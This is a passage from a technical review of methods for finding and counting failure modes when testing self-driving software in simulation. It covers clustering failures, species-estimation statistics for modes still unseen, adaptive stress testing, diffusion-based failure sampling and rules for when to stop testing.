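The distance in step 2 doesn't always match how similar an engineer would consider two failures. The list 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999 describes a car that cuts in, slows down and gets hit. If the car brakes for one step longer, the distance from the original is 1. If it never cuts in, the 6 becomes a 0 and the distance is also 1, although this may be a different problem for the software. If the same events start three steps later, the distance is 3. Humeniuk and colleagues limited such errors by tuning the method on about 100 failures that they had sorted by hand into seven groups, so the number of modes partly reflects their judgement.

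Counting modes also changed how the search methods compared. For one of the driving programs, a genetic algorithm that searched over the cars' starting positions and speeds found 31% more failures than a random search. Across both programs, it found only about 10% more modes, and that difference was not statistically significant.

### Grouping failures by their explanation

Event codes work for two cars on a highway, but a developer would need a far longer list for city traffic. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, let language models write the categories instead. Their method takes videos of failures and produces a taxonomy, a list of named failure modes with descriptions:

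1. Start at the moment of failure and move backward and forward through the video, keeping a frame only when it differs enough from the last one kept.
2. Have a vision-language model describe the scene and suggest why the failure happened.
3. Have a second model group all the explanations into modes. Repeat this with differently worded instructions, then have the model merge the results into one taxonomy.
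4. Assign each failure to the modes that fit it best, and set aside those that fit none.

Gupta and colleagues checked the method on RoboFail, a set of robot failures in kitchen tasks that experts had sorted into eight modes. They used a language model to score how closely each discovered mode matched each expert mode, then averaged the best scores for the eight expert modes. The merged taxonomy scored 1.0, while single attempts averaged 0.90. BERTopic, a standard tool for grouping texts, scored 0.625, and a version of BERTopic that used a language model scored 0.875.

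This score resembles mode recall, but it can be higher because two expert modes can match the same broad category. It also measures only the list of categories, not whether each failure was assigned to the right one. The first model's explanations agreed with the experts' for 76% of the simulated failures and 57% of the real-robot failures. Gupta and colleagues warn that such models can give plausible but wrong explanations.

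Gupta and colleagues also applied the method to 1,500 videos of collisions and near-misses from the dashcam company Nexar. The videos came from human-driven cars because no public collection of self-driving failures was available. The modes it found included rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at intersections and unsafe cut-ins, along with rarer ones such as failures caused by poor visibility. They closely matched the categories that the US Department of Transportation uses for the events leading up to crashes. Because the videos had no expert labels, Gupta and colleagues could not calculate how many modes the method had missed.

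A category such as "rear-end collision" doesn't identify the software fault behind the accident. The car may have misjudged the distance, predicted that the vehicle ahead would keep moving, or braked too gently. In the kitchen tests, the model also received the robot's planned actions, which helped it distinguish bad plans from good plans that the robot carried out badly. For driving, a developer could give the model the planner's intended path and its predictions for other road users.

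### How broad a failure mode should be

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that no single taxonomy is correct. The failures in the Dynasto experiment, for example, form about 12 modes when grouped by event sequence, but Humeniuk and colleagues also group the main patterns into two broad types, unsafe sideways moves and poor responses to the car ahead. A search that found one failure of each broad type would have a mode recall of 100% by the broad count and about 17% by the finer one.

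People also disagree about whether two failures belong to the same mode. Cui and colleagues checked the labels of 141 simulated drives in a blind audit. The labels agreed exactly in only 41% of cases, mainly because of differences over what counted as a duplicate. They agreed perfectly on which failures were simulator errors.

A useful way for developers to test whether the failures in a mode share a cause is to check whether one repair fixes them all. After changing the software, engineers can re-simulate every failing segment in the mode and move those that still fail into a separate mode. This test only works after a repair. To compare two searches before then, developers have to sort the failures from both by the same rules, preferably without knowing which search found each failure.

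Even an imperfect taxonomy can help with repairs. Gupta and colleagues grouped the collisions of an indoor robot into modes such as thin protruding objects and blank walls. They collected 40,000 more training samples in places with these hazards. Training on these samples reduced the failure rate from 46% to 18%, whereas the same number collected evenly across the building reduced it only to 34%.

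### The chance that the next failure is new

After sorting the failures, a developer knows how many modes the search has found but not how many exist. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species from a limited sample of animals. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953), the statistician I. J. Good published a solution that he credited largely to Alan Turing:

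chance that the next animal belongs to a new species ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of animals in the sample and f₁ is the number of species that appear exactly once. For driving, the animals are failures and the species are failure modes. Suppose a developer finds 60 failures by random testing and sorts them into 12 modes, of which 4 appear once and 2 appear twice. The chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is about 4/60, or 7%.

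To see why this works, suppose we pick one of the 60 failures at random. Its mode is missing from the other 59 only if it is one of the 4 failures that are alone in their modes, so it would have been new to the developer in 4 cases out of 60.

The argument applies to a sample of 59 failures instead of 60, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) rely on this in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, which proposes the formula for deciding when to release software. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of the samples, so a developer with one sample can easily get a figure that is too low, even though the estimate is an upper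 bound on average. In the example with 60 failures, the estimate's standard error is nearly 5 percentage points.

The meaning of the 7% depends on where the failures came from. If they came from a random sample of the archive, 7% is the estimated share of all the archive's failures that belong to unseen modes. With a failure rate of 1%, about one segment in 1,500 would fail in a way the developer has not seen. If the failures came from a collection of unusual situations, the estimate would apply only to that collection. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make the same distinction for software bugs. Reports from ordinary users reflect what users will encounter, whereas bugs found by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, reflect how the tool generates those inputs.

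*STADS* (2018), which applies the species model to fuzzing, also covers the case in which no test has failed. The tester groups the tests by some other property, such as the program behaviour they trigger. An error would count as a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of seeing any new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance of an error. For random driving tests, this bound is often too loose to be useful. If 1,000 random segments all pass and 50 kinds of situation appear exactly once among them, the bound is 5%, but the 1,000 passes alone already give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

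### How many modes are missing

A developer may also want to estimate the number of unseen modes. Anne Chao derived a lower bound in 1984, which Chao and Colwell (2017) review in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*. If S is the number of modes found and f₂ is the number found exactly twice, then

estimated total = S + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

For the 60 failures, this gives 12 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 16 modes, so the estimated mode recall is 12/16, or 75%.

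*Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* gives a short proof. Let λ be the number of times a mode should appear in the sample on average. The mode then appears zero times with probability e^(−λ), once with probability λe^(−λ), and twice with probability λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding each of these over all the modes gives the expected values of f₀ (the number of unseen modes), f₁ and f₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

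(sum of λe^(−λ))² ≤ (sum of e^(−λ)) × (sum of λ²e^(−λ))

In terms of the expected counts, this is f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The two sides are equal when all the modes are equally common. Very common modes add almost nothing to any of the sums, so the estimate is also close to the truth when the rare modes are about equally common, even if the very common ones are not. When no mode appears exactly twice, Chao and Colwell replace f₁²/(2f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1)/2.

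Because 16 is a lower bound on the total, 75% is an optimistic estimate of mode recall. The data can't provide a matching upper bound. *Estimating the number of classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) shows that confidence intervals for the number of classes are necessarily one-sided. The missing 7% of failures could come from 4 modes that each cause 1.7% of all failures, or from 400 modes that each cause 0.017%, and a sample of 60 would look much the same. A developer can therefore report that at least about 4 modes are missing, but can't rule out hundreds.

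The estimate is also unstable when it depends on so few modes. The table shows how one more random failure would change it.

| The 61st failure belongs to | Estimated total | Estimated mode recall | Chance that the next failure is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mode already seen three or more times | 16 | 75% | 6.6% |
| A mode seen twice | 20 | 60% | 6.6% |
| A mode seen once | 13.5 | 89% | 4.9% |
| A new mode | 19.3 | 68% | 8.2% |

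A single failure can change the estimated recall by 15 percentage points, but it changes the estimated chance that the next failure will be a new failure mode by less than 2 points, so that chance is safer to report than recall.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes using such estimates to predict the effect of further tests. If the four missing modes are equally common, each has a 36% chance of remaining unseen after another 60 random failures, and the chance that the next failure is new would fall from 7% to about 2.4%. The decline would be slower if some of the missing modes are rarer than assumed here.

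These estimates also depend on how the developer groups the failures. If the developer merged the 12 modes into 5 broad ones that each contained several failures, no mode would appear just once, so the estimated recall would rise to 100% and the estimated chance of a new mode would fall to zero. With a finer grouping into 25 modes, of which 12 appear once and 6 twice, the estimates would be 68% and 20%. The Leiden algorithm puts every failure in a group, which saves people from inspecting outliers. But because step 3 of the grouping links even the strangest failure to its nearest neighbours, few modes will have a single member and f₁ will be too low. Wrong explanations make f₁ too high. If a language model mistakenly put two failures from common modes into new modes of their own, the estimated total would rise from 16 to 23.

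Overlapping segments can also hide missing modes. If each of the four rare failures appeared in two segments cut from the same recording, the developer would count four modes seen twice and none seen once, and would conclude that nothing was missing. Chao and Colwell describe a version of the estimator, called Chao2, that avoids this by counting the sampling units in which each species appears. A developer could use whole drives as the units, so that a mode found in two segments of one drive counts once.

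### Adaptive searches and side samples

Both formulas assume random sampling. Good's requires a random sample of animals, and Chao and Colwell's requires random, independent sampling units. Most efficient methods for finding failures violate this assumption by design, which can make the estimates too high or too low.

A search that concentrates on known problems makes the list of modes look complete. Suppose cut-ins account for 70% of the failures in an archive and a search selects only cut-ins. After 60 failures, it may have found every cut-in mode several times. Then f₁ is zero and so is the estimated chance of a new mode, even though the other 30% of failures belong to modes the search could not find.

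A search that avoids familiar segments, such as the one by Parashar and colleagues, makes the list of failure modes look less complete than it is. If the search finds 12 failures in 12 different modes, f₁ is 12 and f₂ is 0. The estimated chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is 100%, and the estimated total is 12 + 12 × 11/2 = 78 modes, even if only those 12 exist. Removing near-copies, as Humeniuk and colleagues do, has a similar effect, because the formulas depend on how often each mode recurs. The developer should remove a second recording of the same event but keep a similar failure from a different drive.

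A separate random sample avoids these errors. The developer simulates randomly chosen segments, sorts their failures by the same rules, and counts how many belong to modes the search has missed. Suppose 2,000 random segments contain 20 failures, 3 of them in missed modes. Then about 15% of all failures belong to missed modes, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 38%. This method works however the search chose its segments. It needs more simulations than one might expect from the segment-recall audits described earlier, because only the failures in the sample are informative. At Zoox's rate of one collision in 615 segments, finding 20 failures would take about 12,300 simulations.

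The 15% is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure mode recall. A mode that causes one failure in 10,000 will almost certainly be missing from the side sample too.

A developer who uses importance sampling can correct for the uneven selection without a separate sample, as long as the draws are independent and the selection probabilities stay fixed. The argument about setting one failure aside still works if each failure counts by its weight:

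share of segments that fail in unseen modes ≈ (1/n) × sum of the weights of failures that are alone in their mode

Here n is the number of segments drawn, including those that pass. Suppose 2,000 draws produce four modes with a single failure each, and three of these failures have a weight of 0.2 and the fourth 1.8. The estimate is (3 × 0.2 + 1.8)/2,000, or 0.12% of segments. It has the same weaknesses as the weighted estimate of the failure rate.

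These estimates apply only to the version of the software that was tested. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a bug to a closed door, because users can't reach the bugs behind it until someone fixes it. In a simulated drive, a collision after three seconds can hide a second mistake that the car would have made after six. When engineers fix the first fault, the second appears as a new failure mode, and the earlier sample contains no evidence of it. Developers therefore need a new random sample after a major repair.

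### When testing can stop

Developers can't test until they have found every mode, so they need a rule for stopping. Cui and colleagues propose one for generative simulators, which create new traffic and sensor images during the drive. The tester looks at the most recent simulated drives and stops when three conditions hold:

- The drives have added little to the range of situations covered.
- They have revealed few or no new valid failure modes.
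- The confidence interval for the failure rate is narrow enough.

The share of simulator errors must also be low, and every required situation must have been tested. The tester chooses the limits and how many recent drives to check. In Cui and colleagues' pool of drives, their method met the rule after 66 drives. Selecting drives only for variety took 109 drives and included failures caused by the simulator. Cui and colleagues do not claim that meeting the rule proves the software safe, or that 66 drives would be enough elsewhere.

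The second condition is more informative here than in an ordinary archive because the pool had a high failure rate. At a failure rate of 1%, 66 random segments have about a 50% chance of containing no failures, so they would often reveal no new modes even if many existed. The third condition guards against this only if the tester sets a strict limit, because the failure rate could still be as high as 4% after 66 tests without a failure.

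The developer can avoid the problem by counting failures instead of drives. If 7% of failures belong to unseen modes, there is about a one-in-four chance that the next 20 random failures include none from those modes. To be 95% confident that unseen modes account for less than 5% of failures, the developer needs 59 random failures that all belong to known modes. At a failure rate of 1%, this takes about 5,900 simulations. As with an audit of segment recall, the developer has to set the list of known modes and the number of failures to check before starting.

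Fuzzing has a similar stopping problem. Testers estimate how much of a program their inputs could ever reach, then use the estimate to set the budget and decide when to stop. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) treats the reliability of these estimates as an open question.

### Giving serious failures more weight

Mode recall gives equal weight to a scraped bumper and an injured cyclist. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) instead weights failures by their consequences. Its experiment covers airline bookings rather than driving. It uses 824 recorded trials in which a GPT-4o agent handled bookings for simulated customers, with 6 to 17 trials of each of 70 tasks.

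They gave each task an impact score before looking at any results. A task with an irreversible action scored 5, and one that only looked up information scored 1. Their method, a form of Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each task. At each step it draws a rate at random from each task's range, multiplies it by the impact score, and runs the task with the highest product. It then updates that task's range with the result. Tasks with few trials have wide ranges, so the method sometimes draws a high rate for them and runs them again. The version that performed best with few trials also used features of the tasks, such as whether they involved a payment, to predict failure rates for tasks it had not yet run.

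With 50 trials, this version found failures with a total impact of 215, or 86% of the highest total possible with 50 trials. Spreading the trials evenly over the tasks reached 62, or 25%. The advantage shrank as the number of trials grew, because an even spread of 700 trials covered most of the 824.

The total doesn't measure variety, since a task that fails ten times counts ten times. The highest possible total with 50 trials was 250, from 50 failures with an impact of 5 each, and all 50 could have come from a few tasks. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more diverse ones.

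A developer who wants both could count each mode once and weight it by its severity. In the example that opened this section, suppose that late braking and scraping a parked car each have a severity of 1 and hitting a cyclist has a severity of 10. The first search found two modes with a combined severity of 2 out of 12, so its severity-weighted mode recall is 17%, compared with 67% unweighted. If the developer also multiplies by frequency, the late-braking mode has a weight of 7, the parked-car mode 2 and the cyclist mode 10. The two modes that the first search found then account for 9/19, or 47%, of the expected harm, although the search found 80% of the failing segments.

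After simulating a driving segment, the developer can calculate a failure's severity from the impact speed and who was hit. To choose segments beforehand, the developer would have to rely on rougher signs, such as high speed or nearby pedestrians. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a badly chosen impact score can lead a tester to neglect situations with serious consequences. The developer also can't assign severity weights to unseen modes, so if 7% of failures belong to those modes, they could account for far more than 7% of the harm.

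## Generating new scenarios instead of selecting recorded ones

Every method described so far chooses from recorded driving, so none can find a failure in a situation that no vehicle has recorded. Developers can also create situations by adding errors to what the vehicle perceives, changing how another driver behaves, or building a scene that never took place. This can expose failures that an archive doesn't contain, but developers then need another way to judge how likely those failures are and how many remain.

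### Searching for a likely way to crash

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. The method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and the results contributed to that system's certification. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to self-driving cars. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop with three steps:

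1. A program that learns by trial and error chooses a disturbance for the next moment, such as an error in the perceived position of another car.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance and lets the driving software respond.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred, and the program receives a reward based on both.

Warner and colleagues, who tested a commercial self-driving truck system, used these rewards:

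- at each step, log p(a), where p(a) is the probability density of the position error a
- on a collision, 0
- at the end of a drive without a collision, −α − c × (smallest distance to another vehicle)

The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so among sequences that cause a collision, the most likely one has the highest total. The penalty in the last line steers the program toward sequences that cause a collision. In the main experiments, α was 5,000 and c was 1,000, so missing the other vehicle by 2 meters subtracted 7,000 from the total. A collision with a log-probability of −3,000 would therefore score higher than a 2-meter miss with a log-probability of −1,500.

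A heavier penalty can produce more collisions from less plausible errors. In tuning runs, raising the penalty α from 500 to 10,000 increased the share of drives that ended in a collision from 45% to 96% but lowered the average log-probability from about −2,500 to −5,400. AST's failure rate therefore depends partly on its settings and doesn't measure how dangerous the software is.

### Learning to produce varied failures

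Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, point out that searches like AST tend to converge on a single failure mode. Their alternative, diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), trains a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random numbers into new examples resembling its training data. Here the examples are sequences of disturbances:

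1. Draw sequences at random according to how likely they are, simulate them, and record how close each came to a failure.
2. Train the diffusion model to produce a sequence for a requested closeness to failure.
3. Request sequences that come closer to failure, and simulate them.
4. Retrain the model on the most dangerous sequences so far, and repeat until it reaches the failure threshold.

In a simulated moon landing, 91% of AST's sequences caused a failure, compared with 67% for DiFS. To measure variety, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 failures by random simulation and calculated what share had a generated failure close by. The share was 3% for AST and 88% for DiFS.

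*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found a similar trade-off with the cross-entropy method. In one scenario, that method produced a higher share of failures than a diffusion model, but it oversampled a rare failure mode and undersampled two other regions.

### A truck that passed 2,000 random tests

Earlier tests of AST and DiFS on driving used simple academic planners. Warner and colleagues, at Stanford University and the truck developer Torc Robotics, tested whether the methods also work on commercial software, which fails much less often. In their main scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the truck's software receives a slightly wrong position for that vehicle. When the position errors were random, the truck crashed in 40% of simulations using a simple car-following formula and in none using the commercial planner.

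The position errors come from a bell-shaped distribution that widens with distance. The standard deviation is 2 meters along the road for a vehicle 50 meters ahead, and about 0.2 meters across the road for a vehicle 4 meters to the side. Warner and colleagues trained AST and DiFS on 1,000 simulations each and then tested them on 300 more.

| Method | Test simulations | Share with a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability |
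|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (Monte Carlo) | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 | −1,491 |

AST needed about a twentieth as much simulation as DiFS to find a collision, but its collisions required much less likely errors. If both kinds of collision took equally long to develop, a difference of 1,379 in log-probability would make a typical AST sequence about 10⁵⁹⁹ times less likely. The DiFS collisions had likelihoods similar to those of ordinary random simulations, so engineers have more reason to worry about them.

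DiFS found only nine collisions in its 300 test simulations, along with ten near-misses. In four of the collisions, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. DiFS may have found so few collisions partly because it was trained on fewer simulations than the 100,000 that Delecki and colleagues had used for the moon landing.

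Neither 94.6% nor 3.1% estimates how often the truck would crash, because both methods choose errors that lead to crashes. The random tests produced no collisions in 2,000 simulations, so the developer can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below 0.15% in this scenario and with these errors.

Warner and colleagues treat their error distribution as an upper limit set by a safety requirement; they did not measure the errors of a real sensor. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. This holds for the size of the errors but not necessarily for their timing. The model draws a new error at each moment, so long runs of errors in the same direction are very unlikely. A real perception system could misplace a vehicle in the same direction for a whole second, and the simulation would then underestimate the risk even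 if each error was small.

### Finding common patterns in the errors

An engineer can't tell what to fix from a list of several hundred position errors, so Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA) to 300 AST failures. PCA finds a few patterns that can be added together in different amounts to reproduce as much of the variation among the sequences as possible. Each failure is then described by a short list of these amounts, which a standard clustering algorithm can use to group similar failures.

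This gave three groups. Warner and colleagues converted each group back into a typical sequence of position errors, which they call an "eigenfailure", and ran these sequences in the simulator. The sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested, even though the first three patterns explained only 40% of the variation, so much of the remaining variation was probably irrelevant to the crash. The largest values came just before the collision, so engineers know which moments to examine.

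The three groups may not be the planner's only failure modes, because they come from a single type of maneuver and from AST, which tends to repeat one kind of failure. They also contain artifacts of the search. A collision required the perceived position to shift left, but AST first shifted it right, which served no purpose.

Warner and colleagues conclude that errors along the road affect the outcome more than sideways errors, because errors along the road varied more among the failures. That variation could also arise because the model allows larger errors along the road to begin with. An error that varies freely from one crash to the next may in fact affect the outcome less than one that is nearly always the same.

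### Turning near-misses into collisions

A developer can also start from an ordinary drive and change it slightly. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, do this with Foresee, a tool that looks for near-misses in simulated drives that ended without a failure:

1. Find the moments when another road user came close to the car or crossed its path, or would have come close if the car had moved slightly differently.
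2. Rank these moments by risk and keep up to four per drive.
3. Cut a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each moment.
4. Make four variants of the clip by replacing the nearest road user with a similar one or changing its steering, and simulate them.

The experiments used two driving systems in the CARLA simulator. The table gives the average number of collisions found with 10-second clips. SelfOracle, one of the alternatives, picks moments when the camera images look unfamiliar.

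| How the moments were chosen | InterFuser | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 21 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 |
| Foresee | 94 | 28 |

Across both systems, Foresee found 2.3 times as many collisions as random choice and 1.4 times as many as SelfOracle. Most of the gain came from InterFuser. Naziri and Stocco also ran Foresee on drives in which DriveFuzz, a tool that alters whole scenarios, had not caused a failure. DriveFuzz had found 33 failures in InterFuser, and Foresee found 31 more.

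In a test on Apollo, a driving system used in industry, such changes revealed a fault that led to crashes not seen in the original drives. When another vehicle strayed into its lane, Apollo swerved sharply and began to weave from side to side. The weaving sometimes grew until the car left its lane and hit a wall, a pole or a bench.

To estimate how many collisions Foresee had missed, Naziri and Stocco created a clip around nearly every second of InterFuser's drives and altered each one. With 10-second clips, this exhaustive search found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours, while Foresee found 94 in 6.4 hours, or 40% as many. With 6-second clips, the exhaustive search found 271 and Foresee found 73, or 27% as many. The exhaustive total therefore depends on clip length. One dangerous encounter can also produce several of the collisions in that total, because the clips overlap.

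Foresee stays closer to ordinary driving than a search that generates the whole scene, but its changes can still be unrealistic. Naziri and Stocco describe the steering changes as slight, yet the tool picks the angle at random from the full range that CARLA accepts. Some of the resulting swerves may hardly ever happen in traffic.

### Scoring coverage without a complete list

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by comparing several search methods with one another. Its own method generates scenarios with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most dangerous ones. A classifier predicts whether a simple simulator and a realistic one would give the same pass-or-fail result for a scenario. SimFusion uses the simple simulator if the classifier predicts the same result, and the realistic one otherwise. On average, this found 2.1 times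 as many confirmed failures as using only the realistic simulator, with 31% fewer realistic simulations.

To score coverage, Sorokin and colleagues pool the failures found by all methods and describe each failure by measurements such as the shortest time to collision and the car's top speed. They then cluster similar failures and calculate the share of clusters in which each method found a failure.

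| Method | Emergency braking | Cut-in | Highway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 23% | 0% | 22% |
| Realistic simulator only | 60% | 83% | 77% |
| Surrogate model | 11% | 17% | 55% |
| SimFusion | 94% | 100% | 88% |

SimFusion's 100% means that it reached every cluster found by any of the four methods. Failure modes that all four missed aren't counted, so adding a fifth method could lower SimFusion's score even if its results stayed the same. Sorokin and colleagues also set a minimum cluster size of three or six failures, so a failure mode with only one or two examples wouldn't form its own cluster. A developer needs these rare examples to estimate how many modes are still missing.

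SimFusion also misses failures in scenarios it has generated. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and ran them in the realistic one, where 20% failed in the emergency-braking test and 16% in the lane-change test.

### Why recall needs a fixed total

Because an archive is finite, Zoox could count all the collisions in its test set and calculate the share each method found. Generated failures can't be counted this way because the truck's position errors can take infinitely many values.

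A developer can get a total number of failures to measure recall against by dividing the space of scenarios into a grid and counting the cells that contain failures, but that total depends on the size of the cells. Sorokin and colleagues' emergency-braking scenario has three parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's distance from the pedestrian when the pedestrian starts to cross. Dividing each parameter into ten ranges gives 1,000 cells. Suppose the software fails throughout 10 of these cells, and a search has found one failure in each of 8 of them, for a recall of 80%. If every range is half as wide, the 10 failing cells become 80, and the same 8 failures give a recall of 10%. Zhao and colleagues criticize coverage targets for this arbitrariness and add that even 100% coverage doesn't measure how much risk remains.

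Random simulation can provide a reference set, as it did for Delecki and colleagues, but it takes a lot of computation when failures are rare. In the moon landing, about one sequence in 1.8 million failed, so they needed 2 billion simulations to collect 1,000 failures. This would have taken 520 days on a single processor core. A developer who could run that many simulations for every software version would have little need for a search method.

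The total number of failures in an archive also depends on choices such as the failure threshold and the simulator's settings. But once the developer has fixed these, every method selects from the same list of segments.

### How often a generated failure would happen

A random sample of a fleet's driving already reflects exposure, or how often each situation occurs, so each segment can count equally toward the failure rate. A generated scenario has no such weight. The developer has to supply one:

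failures per mile = sum over all kinds of situation of [occurrences per mile × share of occurrences that fail]

Suppose the software fails in 20% of generated cut-ins of a certain kind. Such cut-ins cause one failure every 50,000 miles if they happen once in 10,000 miles of real driving, but one every 50 million miles if they happen once in 10 million. The simulations would be identical in both cases, so the developer needs data about real traffic to decide which problem to fix first.

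Zhao and colleagues say that testers can still estimate the remaining risk from generated tests if they know how likely scenarios are, both within and across categories. These likelihoods are hard to estimate for the rare situations that make generation attractive, because such situations seldom appear in driving data.

Recorded exposure is also limited to the roads, seasons and traffic in which the fleet drove, so it may not apply to a new city. Filtering the recordings distorts it too, as in the archive of interesting interactions that Sinha and colleagues used.

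### What the fleet has never met

The strongest argument for generation is that rare events are often missing from the logs. If an event occurs on average once in M miles, the chance that it appears at least once in m miles is

1 − e^(−m/M)

An event that occurs once in a million miles has about a 5% chance of appearing in 50,000 miles, the size of Zoox's test set. A developer would need about 3 million miles for a 95% chance of recording one. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would contain about 271 such events, but an event that occurs once in a billion miles would have only a 24% chance of appearing in them.

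Such rare events matter because there may be so many kinds of them. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares driving data to a record of a million lottery tickets, which probably contains no million-dollar prize, and argues that events too rare to appear in the data can together pose a serious risk. If 1,000 kinds of event each happened once in a billion miles, together they would happen once in a million miles. Waymo's driverless miles would include about 238 of those kinds, so the next event would have about a three in four chance of being a kind not yet recorded.

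Waymo fills such gaps by generating scenes with its World Model. The model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can produce scenes that Waymo's vehicles never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, and an elephant. Engineers can also change the weather in a scene, add other road users, or turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded.

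Even with a scenario generator, people may not think of the event that needs testing. Koopman points out that an unfamiliar situation may consist of ordinary things in an unusual combination. A person with a hand on a stop sign's pole may be a pedestrian waiting to cross or a construction worker about to turn the sign around, and the car should respond differently to each. A generator that can place people and signs will include this case only if someone asks for the combination or the search happens to produce it.

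### The case for starting with recordings

Sinha and colleagues prefer selecting from logs to "potentially brittle synthetic scenario generation". A generated failure may depend on an impossible movement, an unrealistic sensor error or a flaw in the simulated scene. Simulators can disagree about failures even in simple scenarios. The two that Sorokin and colleagues used agreed on whether a scenario failed in 78.5% of cases for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Warner and colleagues did not test whether their simulated collisions could happen with a real truck.

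Starting from a recording removes some of these doubts, because the road layout and the initial positions of the traffic are real, but replayed traffic can also cause false collisions.

Selection and generation can also work together. Sinha and colleagues describe sampling within a single segment as a separate problem that complements their own. A method like BAMS could choose which recorded segments to examine, and a method like DiFS could then vary the sensor errors or the other drivers' behavior within each one. The overall failure rate would be

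failure rate = (1/N) × sum over all N segments of [probability of failure within the segment]

This keeps the archive's exposure information and adds variations that the fleet didn't encounter. It could also find failures that a few repeated simulations would miss. If a segment leads to a collision in 1 of 1,000 simulations, then 32 random simulations, the number used in the Waymo experiment, have a 3% chance of including a collision.

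The developer still needs a realistic model of how sensor errors and driver behavior vary, and has to weight the generated failures by their likelihood to estimate the failure rate. The combination also can't produce situations that start out unlike anything in the archive, so a developer who wants to test the car's response to an elephant would probably still have to generate that scenario from scratch.
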